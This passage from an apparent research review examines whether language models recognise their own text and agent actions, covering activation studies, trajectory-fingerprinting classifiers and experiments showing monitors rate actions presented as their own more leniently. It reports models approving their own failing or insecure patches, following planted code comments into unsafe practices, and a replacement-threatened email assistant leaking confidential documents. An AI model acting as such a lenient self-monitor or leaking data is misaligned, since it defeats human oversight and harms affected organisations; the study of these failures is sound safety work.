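The model also seems to use this direction without intervention. When the researchers removed it, the share of texts the model identified as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers on unrelated tasks did not change. In another test, they added the direction only while the model was reading the text, not at the point where it answered. This still changed which texts it identified as its own, and when it had to choose between two texts, it could switch its choice.

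None of this made the model better at recognising its own work, because it claimed or disowned texts regardless of who had written them. The base model gives better evidence of unused information, because the direction was slightly more active on self-written text there too, yet the model's answers were no better than guessing. Stronger activation went with a higher probability of claiming the text only in the chat model, and the correlation was weak, at just over 0.1 in one dataset.

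These experiments used summaries, continuations of existing texts and answers to questions, not code or agent actions. The direction might work differently on code. The texts that activated it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those with the most negative activations were unpleasant or technically complex. A model might therefore tend to classify a shell command as not its own just because the command looks technical.

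### Information that does not reach the answer

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models have information about authorship but fail to express it. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and law. When shown a single answer and asked whether they had written it, the models averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy.

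The researchers then used the models' hidden states, which are the activations at a given layer. They took the final layer's state at the end of each text, which the model uses to choose its next word. From a set of labelled texts, they found the 64 directions that best captured the states for a model's own text, and another 64 for text from another source. For a new text with hidden state *h*, they calculated how strongly *h* lined up with each set:

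*E*(own) = ‖*V*(own)ᵀ*h*‖ and *E*(other) = ‖*V*(other)ᵀ*h*‖

Here *V* holds the 64 directions for each kind of text. If *E*(own) was larger, the method labelled the text as the model's own. It then pushed *h* towards the word for its answer, so that the model would output that word. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

A classifier built from labelled examples made the decision, and the last step forced the model to output it, so these figures don't show that the models had become better at recognising themselves. The hidden states contain enough information for a classifier to identify the author, but, as with classifiers trained on code, the model itself may not be able to use it. The classifier also did much better when the other source was very different. With Qwen's hidden states, it scored 99.5% against human text, but 73.5% against DeepSeek's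 and 65.7% against Llama's.

Another result from Zhou and colleagues bears more directly on self-recognition. They plotted Qwen's hidden states for its own texts, human texts and ChatGPT's texts. When the prompt asked Qwen whether it had written the text, its own texts were further from the rest, and the human and ChatGPT texts overlapped. One would expect this if the question led the model to sort texts into its own and everyone else's. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which can make groups look more separate than they are.

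They attribute the poor answers to information lost when the model converts its hidden state into probabilities for the next word. That can't be the whole explanation, because any one-word answer has to leave out almost everything in the hidden state. The loss doesn't explain why the model leaves out authorship when the question is about authorship.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) reports even higher accuracy from activations. Three Llama models and a Mistral model, Ministral 3 8B, each summarised 8,192 BBC news articles in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged each model's activations over each summary and trained a simple classifier to separate the model's summaries from the BBC's own. The AUC was at least 0.998 when the model also saw the article and at least 0.985 when it saw only the summary. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching the summaries'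 lengths changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Again, the comparison was with human text, so the classifier may have learned to detect machine text in general. Ardoin and colleagues tested this by taking a classifier trained on one model's activations and giving it summaries by a different model. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B separated Ministral's summaries from human ones with 98.7% accuracy, slightly above the 98.0% it reached on Llama's own. A classifier that recognised only its own model's text should have failed to separate Ministral's summaries from the human ones.

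Ministral's classifier was more selective, as its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to between 77% and 81% on those by Llama models. But if the test had equal numbers of human and machine summaries, even this classifier must have labelled more than half of the Llama summaries as Ministral's. The activations therefore contain some information about which model wrote a summary, but much of what the classifiers learned was common to all the models.

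A more direct test would be to have a different model read the same texts. If that model's activations revealed the author just as well, the information would come from the text and not from anything the author model had learned about its own style.

Ardoin and colleagues also showed that a developer can deliberately add a signature. They added a small random pattern to a model's activations at every step as it wrote. They gave two copies of the same model different patterns, had an unaltered copy read the texts, and trained a classifier on that copy's activations to tell which of the two had written each text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 was 99.1 on whole texts. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3% when another program paraphrased the texts, and performance was little better than chance when the text came from a different family of models.

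A developer could use such signatures to trace which copy of an agent wrote something, but they don't show what a model can recognise without help. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ardoin and colleagues report tests on code or agent actions. A short command leaves a model few choices, so it may have little room for a signature.

### Inserting words into a model's reply

A model can also recognise its own output by checking whether it had been about to produce it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

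A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" was an odd reply. Or it could draw on what it had computed before the reply, including which word it was likely to say next. To test the second possibility, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it.

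Adding the pattern after the inserted reply did not have a similar effect, and a pattern for an unrelated word had less effect than the matching one. Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 combinations of sentence and word, and found the strongest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. He stresses that such abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on the setting.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result. In five kinds of test, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that its reply had been inserted. When the researchers replaced part of what the model had stored from the prompt with a version that matched the inserted reply, the probability fell to 0.16 in one test and below 0.01 in the others. They also found that this kind of detection works differently from a model's unprompted response to its own text, which depends partly on how surprising the text is.

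These results are hard to apply to monitoring. Lindsey tested single words, not code or actions, and a random word is much easier to notice than a plausible command that another model might have chosen. When St. Amand and colleagues showed untrained models a single whole answer in the assistant turn, the models did little better than guessing at whether they or an equally rated rival had written it. A monitor that receives a finished patch in a user's message has no record of intending to write it.

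Placing text in the assistant's turn may itself affect whether a model treats that text as its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models by placing the same message in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. In 13 of the models, the activations distinguished the message in the assistant's turn from the other two. Because the words were identical, this difference came from the message's place in the conversation, not its style.

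## Classifiers that identify a model from its agent actions

An agent's trajectory records the files it opened, the commands it ran and what it did when a command failed, as well as the code it submitted. In four studies from 2026, researchers trained classifiers on such records, and the classifiers could usually identify which model the agent used. In the only study that tested its classifiers on an unfamiliar harness, they did no better than chance.

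### What a trajectory shows without its prose

Suppose an online shop applies a discount twice, and two agents fix the bug with the same one-line change. They use different models in the same harness. With its messages removed, the first agent's trajectory might look like this:

```
search  "discount"
read    cart.py, lines 30-60
test    test_cart.py           1 failed
edit    cart.py                error: text to replace not found
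read    cart.py, lines 38-46
edit    cart.py                done
test    test_cart.py           passed
test    whole project          passed
submit
```

The second agent takes a shorter route:

```
read    cart.py
edit    cart.py                error: text to replace not found
edit    cart.py                done
read    cart.py
submit
```

The two patches are identical, but the agents' actions differ in several ways:

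- The first agent starts with a search, and the second opens a file straight away.
- The first asks for a range of lines, and the second asks for the whole file.
- After the error, the first rereads the code before trying again, while the second retries at once.
- The first runs tests three times, and the second only looks over its edit.
- The first keeps checking after the relevant test has passed, and the second submits after one look.

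One pair of trajectories is weak evidence of how two models differ, because the same model may take different steps on another run, and the bug and the harness determine some of the steps. Both agents had to open and edit `cart.py`, and the error message came from the harness. A classifier needs many trajectories to find habits that recur across tasks.

### Habits of coding agents

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Seven used the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models, and the other three each had their own harness. The comparison used 278 to 499 trajectories per agent, mostly from public archives.

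Oderinwale translated every trajectory into standard actions, such as searching, reading, editing, testing and submitting. A program then repeatedly merged the most common pair of neighbouring actions into one unit, until it had 192 units. If agents often test after editing, for example, "edit, test" becomes a single unit. These units describe an agent's routines as well as its separate steps.

A classifier using these routines identified the agent behind a new trajectory 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Oderinwale made sure that no bug appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier had not just memorised how each agent handled particular bugs.

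The table shows how often six of the models, all in the SWE-agent harness, followed three habits that Oderinwale measured.

| Model | Searched or read at least twice before the first edit | Ran a test within five steps of an edit | Made five edits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 88% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% | 90% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 | 97% | 18% | 2% |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
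| GPT-4 | 21% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 97% | 32% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus behave similarly although different companies made them, and the classifier confused them most (F1 between 0.20 and 0.30). Claude 4 behaves quite differently from both and was one of the two easiest agents to identify. Its 0% for testing may be partly due to how actions were labelled. The newer Claude models did much of their work through shell commands, some of which may have run tests that the program did not count.

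The overall accuracy of 85.7% probably overstates how well the classifier can separate models, because some agents were identifiable by their harness. Agentless, one of the three other harnesses, took Claude 3.5 through the same 13-step routine on every bug, and a classifier can recognise that routine without learning anything about Claude 3.5.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate classifier for each harness. They wanted customers to be able to check whether an online service runs the model it advertises. They tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in the harnesses OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent.

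Every model did three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

- Fix a function that mishandles blank text. One version of the instructions also asks for a test run.
- Run the tests, then fix a function that checks for even numbers. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- Change how a program tidies usernames. In one version, an old test contradicts the instructions.

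The six trajectories made one sample. The researchers took 272 measurements from each sample, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit, and compared them with those from 15 earlier samples of each model. The classifier identified the right model for 91.4% of samples in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.

Their trajectories include a real case similar to the invented example. On the first job, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the project used the function, inspected the tests and ran them, explaining its actions as it went.

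No single habit was enough to identify a model. In OpenCode, the most informative group of measurements typically supplied 12% of the evidence for a correct identification, and it took about 25 groups to supply 80%. A reader who knew only one or two of a model's quirks would have much less evidence than the classifier.

Of the 272 measurements, 58 concern what the agent said, such as whether it announced a plan to test or reported a successful check. Wang and colleagues reworded the final replies of six models by a fixed rule, and the classifier's accuracy did not change. But the classifier still had the agents' earlier messages, so these results don't show how well actions alone would identify a model. A monitor would also usually have one trajectory, not six from tasks designed to bring out differences between models.

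### Web agents and the role of timing

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a website could tell which model was operating a visitor's browser, using none of the agent's prose. A website can record clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, but not what the agent writes to its user.

The researchers tested 14 models that can read screenshots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and nine open-weight models they ran themselves. Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia from the 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES datasets, and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon from WebShop and DeepShop. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed them the page only as an image.

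A script on each page recorded the events, and the researchers reduced every visit to 41 measurements. These included the number of clicks, the spread of click positions, how far down the page the agent scrolled and the time between events. The best of their five classifiers combined many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on half of the tasks and tested it on a separate quarter.

Macro-F1 was 0.79 and 0.75 on the two sets of Wikipedia questions, and 0.74 and 0.73 on the two sets of shopping tasks. Guessing would have scored about 0.07. The "up to 96% F1" in the paper's abstract is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. The lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop.

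Across all 14 models, accuracy on the FRAMES questions had almost no correlation with how easily the classifier identified a model (*r* = 0.14), so it was not simply sorting models by ability. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and UI-TARS-1.5 only 3%, yet UI-TARS-1.5 was much easier to identify, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.69. By contrast, models asked to pick out their own code mostly chose whichever program looked better.

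The most useful measurements for identifying a model were about timing: how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the first action. A monitor that reads a transcript without timestamps has none of this information.

Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions to test how much the classifier depended on timing. A classifier trained on normal visits did much worse on delayed ones. After retraining on delayed visits, it recovered most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks, and it relied more on where the agent clicked, how often it clicked on links, and how often it pressed keys like Enter and the arrows.

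The retrained classifier still used some timing information because the random delays did not hide every difference in pace. The delay experiment therefore does not show what a monitor could learn from the actions alone.

A smaller experiment with three open-weight models is more informative because it tested the content and timing of actions separately. Classifiers scored between 0.70 and 0.74 using only content, and between 0.80 and 0.94 using only timing, where guessing would score about 0.33. Removing the timestamps would therefore take away the strongest cue but leave a usable signal. However, three models is a small sample, and the content result may not carry over to coding agents, whose transcripts contain nothing like the position of a click.

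The coding studies are better evidence that timing isn't necessary. Wang and colleagues left response times out of their measurements and still identified more than 90% of samples, though the agents' wording helped. Oderinwale relied on the order of actions, but wording may have influenced those results too, because the method labelled each code change partly from a model's description of it.

The classifier also identified models better from longer records. On the web tasks, it scored 0.27 after the first 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it reached on complete visits. Each key press counts as an event, so ten events may amount to typing one word. A monitor that approves commands one at a time would have very little evidence of which model is acting if it saw only the current command, and much more if it also saw the preceding steps.

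### How the harness changes the signal

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models again in Browser Use, a harness that gives the model the page's code as well as a screenshot. They wanted to test whether what the classifiers had learned about the models held in any harness. They also tried classifiers on different tasks and on the other website. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores.

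| What differed from training | Models | Nothing changed | After the change | Trained on both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |
| Set of tasks, same website | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| Website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | not tested | 0.07 |

When the harness changed between training and testing, the classifiers did no better than guessing overall. A classifier trained on both harnesses did nearly as well as one trained for a single harness. The models therefore behave distinctively in each harness, but a model's distinctive behaviour in one is almost no help in identifying it in the other.

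The harness determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. A model that reads a web page's code may find a link at once, while the same model with only a picture of the page may have to scroll. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers identify a combination of model and harness, and the same probably applies to coding agents. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a classifier built for one of their three harnesses works in another.

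The effect of changing the task is clearest with Qwen3.5-27B. A classifier trained on other FRAMES questions identified the model almost perfectly on FRAMES (F1 of 0.97), but one trained on the other set of Wikipedia questions scored below 0.02. A stable style should not disappear between two sets of questions on the same website. One possible cause is that the model ran at a different speed when the researchers collected the second set. Classifiers still worked well when the researchers changed the software that ran three of the models, but the researchers did not vary the hardware or its location.

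Instructions can change a model's habits too. In one test, researchers told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, such as starting with one short search and checking results in the order shown. The score of a classifier trained on behaviour under the original instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44. But a classifier trained on behaviour under the new instructions scored 0.96, so the models still carried out the same procedure in recognisably different ways.

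Classifiers also have trouble with models that were not in their training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and measured whether the classifier could tell its visits from those of the other models. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was usually among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier tended to mistake it for a model it had been trained on.

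Wang and colleagues did better, partly because they used four extra models to teach their system to recognise unfamiliar ones. They tested it on 16 models it knew and four others it had never seen. Depending on the harness, it correctly named the model for 71% to 76% of samples from known models, and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of samples from unseen models to a model it knew. Each unseen model was from the same family as some of the 16, so the system could usually tell related models apart.

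### Habits that related models share

If models in the same family act alike, a monitor might mistake another member's actions for its own. On WebShop, Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier scored 0.74 and 0.75 on the two Qwen3-VL models separately but 0.91 when it only had to recognise the family, which suggests that it often confused the two. Most families showed no such pattern, and grouping all the models by family raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

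In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) separated habits that a model family shares from those that differ within it. They used one fixed harness to test six older models: GPT-4o, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each agent had to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's argument. A strict program rejected malformed arguments and returned an error, and the agent could then try again.

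The researchers chose strings that the models' tokenizers would break up differently. A tokenizer is the part of a model that splits text into tokens, and models of the same family tested here share one. With only the result of the first attempt, the classifier was right 66.8% of the time, but it could not tell the two Llama models apart, or the two Qwen models. These figures are what one would expect if it always found the right family and then guessed the size. It would get GPT-4o and Mistral right every time and the other four models half the time:

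(1 + 1 + 4 × ½) / 6 ≈ 66.7%

The repairs after a failed attempt distinguished the sizes. Llama 3 8B often cut the argument short and failed again, while Llama 3 70B more often replaced the troublesome character with its proper code. To use this, the classifier estimated how likely each model was to follow one kind of repair with another, and multiplied these probabilities:

P(repairs | model) = P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *r*₂) × …

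Here *r*₁ is the first repair, *r*₂ the second and so on, and the probabilities also depend on the first error. Suppose an agent shortens the argument twice and then replaces the character. One model might take these steps with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.084, and another with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.036. The first model is the better guess, though further strings can confirm or overturn it.

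The classifier was 96.0% accurate across the six models when it used the order of repairs. It separated the two Llama models with 93% accuracy and the two Qwen models with 97%. With only the counts of repairs, its overall accuracy was 77.0%. These scores combine evidence from 50 strings, and accuracy with a single string was 65.2%. Ordinary commands rarely contain such strings, so a monitor would seldom see these errors.

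Models can also acquire habits from a model outside their family. SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the agents that Oderinwale compared, is a Qwen 2.5 model that its developers trained on trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training of this kind is called distillation, with Claude as the teacher and Qwen as the student. To compare the two, Oderinwale used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two agents' mixes of actions differ:

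JSD(*a*, *b*) = H((*a* + *b*)/2) − ½H(*a*) − ½H(*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two agents' shares of each kind of action, and H is entropy, which is higher when an agent's actions are more varied. The result is 0 if the mixes are the same and 1 if the agents have no actions in common. If two agents have the same mix for three quarters of their steps and no actions in common in the rest, the result is 0.25.

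| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and its distilled student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

The student and its teacher were more alike than any other two agents. They also had the same most distinctive pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test. But Claude 3.5 differed between two harnesses about as much as one generation of a model family typically differed from another. One of those harnesses was Agentless, whose fixed routine leaves the model unusually little choice, so a typical harness may have a smaller effect.

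This is the only teacher-student pair in the study. The ten agents did not include the Qwen model before distillation, so we can't tell how far the training moved it towards Claude. The student had taken on many of its teacher's habits, but it was still one of the two easiest agents to identify.

Models can act alike even without a common developer or teacher. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) showed 100 open-weight models the same recorded trajectories from simulated household tasks and measured the probability each model assigned to every action. Models that assigned similar probabilities also tended to act similarly when the researchers ran them, including models from different families.

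They did not try to identify models. Some research on self-preference suggests that judges favour what they find predictable. If so, a monitor could be lenient towards another developer's agent that acts as the monitor would.

### An outside program does the identifying

A trajectory can therefore carry an authorship signal even without the agent's prose or timestamps, at least in a harness that the classifier was trained on. Related models share part of that signal, and a student model can acquire some of it from its teacher. But every study that identified models used a separate classifier trained on labelled trajectories, and none tested whether the acting model could recognise the actions as its own.

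As with code, a classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model itself could use the signal. Many of the habits concern the frequency or order of actions, such as how often an agent tests after an edit. A program can count these exactly, but a model would have to notice them while reading a transcript.

Oderinwale found that language models were poor at the related task of picking out trajectories that matched a description, such as a certain number of files read or one action following another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average F1 of 0.28, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.15. Oderinwale's search program scored 1.00 only because its results were used as the correct answers, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences in how they read a description. Even so, the low scores suggest that a model could miss patterns in a trajectory that a simple program would find.

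## Experiments on how models judge actions presented as their own

A monitor can judge an action leniently without being able to identify its author. Khullar and colleagues tested for leniency directly by having models rate the same patches and computer actions at different places in a conversation. Models rated an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier output, and the effect was usually strongest when they had actually produced it. They showed little extra leniency towards their own patches in a new conversation.

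### The actions and the three presentations

The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. The main tests used four kinds of action:

- Patches for bug reports from SWE-bench. The model rated how correct each patch was, and the project's own tests showed whether it worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible.
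- Unsafe patches. The researchers planted comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that encouraged insecure practices such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment. The judge then rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
- Computer use. In 200 scenarios, an agent dealt with phishing emails, fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications. The actions were fixed in advance, so no judge had generated them.
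- Email. An assistant under threat of replacement read a company's emails and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

In the fresh-context presentation, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn presentation, the model produced the action and rated it within one response. In the previous-turn presentation, the action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

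### Bad work gains the most

The patches with test results allow the clearest measurement, because the tests show which ratings were right. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a model rates a random working patch above a random failing one.

| Whose patches | Presentation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| The judge's own | Same turn | 0.89 |
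| The judge's own | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Another model's | Same turn | 0.99 |
| Another model's | Previous turn | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, the judge would put about 1 in 100 pairs of its own patches in the wrong order. That rises to 11 in 100 in the same turn and 8 in 100 in the previous turn. Ratings went up more for failing patches than for working ones, narrowing the gap between them.

This kind of shift can make a fixed threshold fail. Suppose a developer blocks every patch rated below 5, and in a fresh context the model rates a failing patch 4 and a working one 8. If presenting the patches as the model's own adds two points to the failing patch and half a point to the working one, the ratings become 6 and 8.5, and neither patch is blocked.

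The bias also affected decisions about unsafe code. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment when the patch appeared as its own work. Approval rose most in the previous-turn presentation. In the same-turn presentation, the planted comment may also influence the rating, as it influenced the patch, because it is still in the conversation when the model rates the patch.

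Some individual ratings moved much further. In the email setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier report on the same bias, found that after researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

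When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code, the bias did not change consistently. In some cases it weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this happened because they had removed the hidden reasoning behind the original action, which made the conversation look less like one the model had actually produced.

### When another model produced the action

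The table above suggests that a model is lenient only towards its own patches, but Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model judged them. Their main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. According to the caption of the ratings figure, GPT-5 wrote all the code and judged it in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged it in the off-policy condition. They also say in their methods section that they present no same-turn results for off-policy actions, but their results include one.

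If the caption is right, the two conditions used the same patches but different judges, so Claude Sonnet 4 might have scored 0.99 because it is less prone to the bias than GPT-5, not because the patches came from another model. If Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge throughout, only the patches differed, which is a better test of authorship. The caption is more likely to be accurate because it is more specific. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and 0.92 holds under either description, because it concerns a judge rating its own patches.

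Tests in which the models rated one another's code give better evidence that authorship matters. For each pair of judge and author, the researchers compared ratings of code presented in a previous turn with ratings in a fresh context. For both correctness and security risk, the shift towards leniency was largest when the judge had written the code. The pattern was similar when models rated the harmfulness of stories based on moral dilemmas.

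According to an appendix, the researchers told the judge in these tests that a different model had produced the output. If they told judges this only about other models' work, the statement could explain part of the difference.

The bias was much less consistent when models rated fixed essays that they had not written. When the essays appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, three of the ten models rated them less harmful on average and seven rated them more harmful. The largest shifts in each direction were 0.74 points more lenient, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 2.42 points harsher, for Gemma 3 27B.

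In the computer-use scenarios, however, models were often lenient towards actions they had not generated. This may be partly because the fresh-context question asked about an action the agent might take, while the other presentations asked about one it had already taken. A model might rate a completed click as less risky because nothing bad has followed. The researchers also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, which may have skewed the results towards models that went along with the presentation.

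These findings matter for testing monitors because developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions, most of which it did not produce. A monitor could do well on such a test but much worse when it judges its own actions in use. Developers might then choose a threshold that lets through more bad actions than they expect.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and action to a new context, even though asking the agent a follow-up question is simple and saves compute by reusing what the agent has already computed on the conversation. They also note that some work on "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct after acting, uses the kind of presentation that produced the bias.

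### Whether the bias depends on recognition

Because the effect is stronger on-policy, Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers "in some way". Other explanations also predict leniency towards a model's own work, though they differ on when it should appear.

| Explanation | Own work in a fresh context | Another source's action presented as the model's own | Telling the model that it produced the action |
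|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Milder ratings | Little or no bias | Milder ratings |
| Familiarity | Milder ratings | More bias when the action is predictable to the judge | No effect |
| Shared blind spots | Milder ratings where the judge can't see the flaw | No effect | No effect |
| Consistency with earlier turns | No effect | Bias | Little effect |
| What the experiments found | Little extra leniency on code | Usually weak on code, clear in computer use | Differences typically within 0.5 points out of 10 |

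The recognition explanation in the table assumes that a model is more lenient towards work it believes to be its own. Two results count against this. First, a reply to a reader's question on Khullar and colleagues' LessWrong post included ratings that models gave their own code in fresh contexts, without any cue to its author. These showed minimal systematic leniency. Second, telling a model that it had written an insecure patch hardly changed its rating. If a belief about authorship caused the leniency, telling the model should have made its rating at least somewhat more lenient.

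The fresh-context result is not conclusive, because models may judge quality too crudely to show a small preference. The same reader pointed out that most of the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Pombal and colleagues that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. But GPT-5 rarely passed failing programs from either source in that study, and such rare mistakes could have little effect on an average rating.

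A weaker version of the recognition explanation fits better. A model might notice when text placed in its own turn is not something it would have written, and discount it. This could explain why other models' patches produced less bias. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models did this with single inserted words that did not fit. But the untrained models that St. Amand and colleagues tested could barely tell whether a whole answer in the assistant turn was their own or an equally rated rival's. Even if models can notice foreign text in their own turn, this would not help a reviewer that receives a patch in a user's message.

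Familiarity is the explanation that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed for self-preference in 2024. Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a judge gives every token of one patch a probability of 0.8 and every token of another a probability of 0.5. Their perplexities are 1.25 and 2, so the first is more familiar to the judge. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

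Khullar and colleagues argue that their design rules out a preference for style, because the judge rates the same action in both presentations. This is a good argument about the effect of presentation, but it does not explain why the effect is larger for a model's own patches, which differ from other models' patches in style and predictability. The judge may not recognise its own patches, and a familiar patch may just fit the conversation better when it appears in the assistant's turn. An experiment could test this by having a judge rate another model's patches that it finds as predictable as its own. The bias should be just as large for those patches if familiarity explains the difference, and smaller if recognition does.

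Shared blind spots cannot explain the main result. In a fresh context, the judge separated its own working and failing patches almost perfectly, so it could detect the faults that it judged leniently in the other presentations. Khullar and colleagues also cite *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui and colleagues, 2025), which reported that models corrected errors from outside sources but not identical errors in their own outputs. Those models therefore did not lack the knowledge needed to correct their own errors.

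The remaining explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said or done. Developers train them to behave as coherent assistants, and a coherent assistant would not normally submit a patch and then call it dangerous. This would explain why an action's place in the conversation mattered more than a statement about its author, and why the bias appeared for computer actions that the judge had not generated. It does not explain why most models became harsher towards essays presented as their own.

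Multiple-choice tests give some evidence about why, apart from recognition, a model might judge its own actions differently. In these tests, a model rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again, and models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen. The researchers also presented other options as the model's choice, to check whether the option it had actually chosen gained more than other options would when presented the same way. The model had not written any of the options, so it had no style of its own to recognise, and an option was its own only in the sense that the model would choose it.

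A model may likewise be readier to defend a patch it wrote than one it would not have chosen, because it usually writes the fix it thinks is right. If agreement with the fix is the only cause, the model should be just as lenient when it sees the patch in a fresh context. It may not be if the leniency also depends on a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier actions.

Together, the results suggest that models judge an action more leniently because of its position in the conversation, and that something about a model's own actions increases this leniency. Recognition could explain the increase, but familiarity and agreement are at least as plausible on current evidence. None of these experiments varied how well a model could recognise its own patches while keeping the presentation fixed, so they can't show that recognition makes a difference.

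### Telling a judge who produced the work

Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only what they told the judge about the author: that the judge had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing. Average scores typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result, since it reports that such labels change scores.

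Ten models judged story outlines rather than finished prose. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 most useful items from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. All the models picked from the same sentences, so wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

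For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. Some selections appeared in more than one pair because each model had made only 30. The researchers then showed the judge each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of another language model. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own. Six both raised scores for that work and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

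The effect was smaller for research proposals, which the researchers had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

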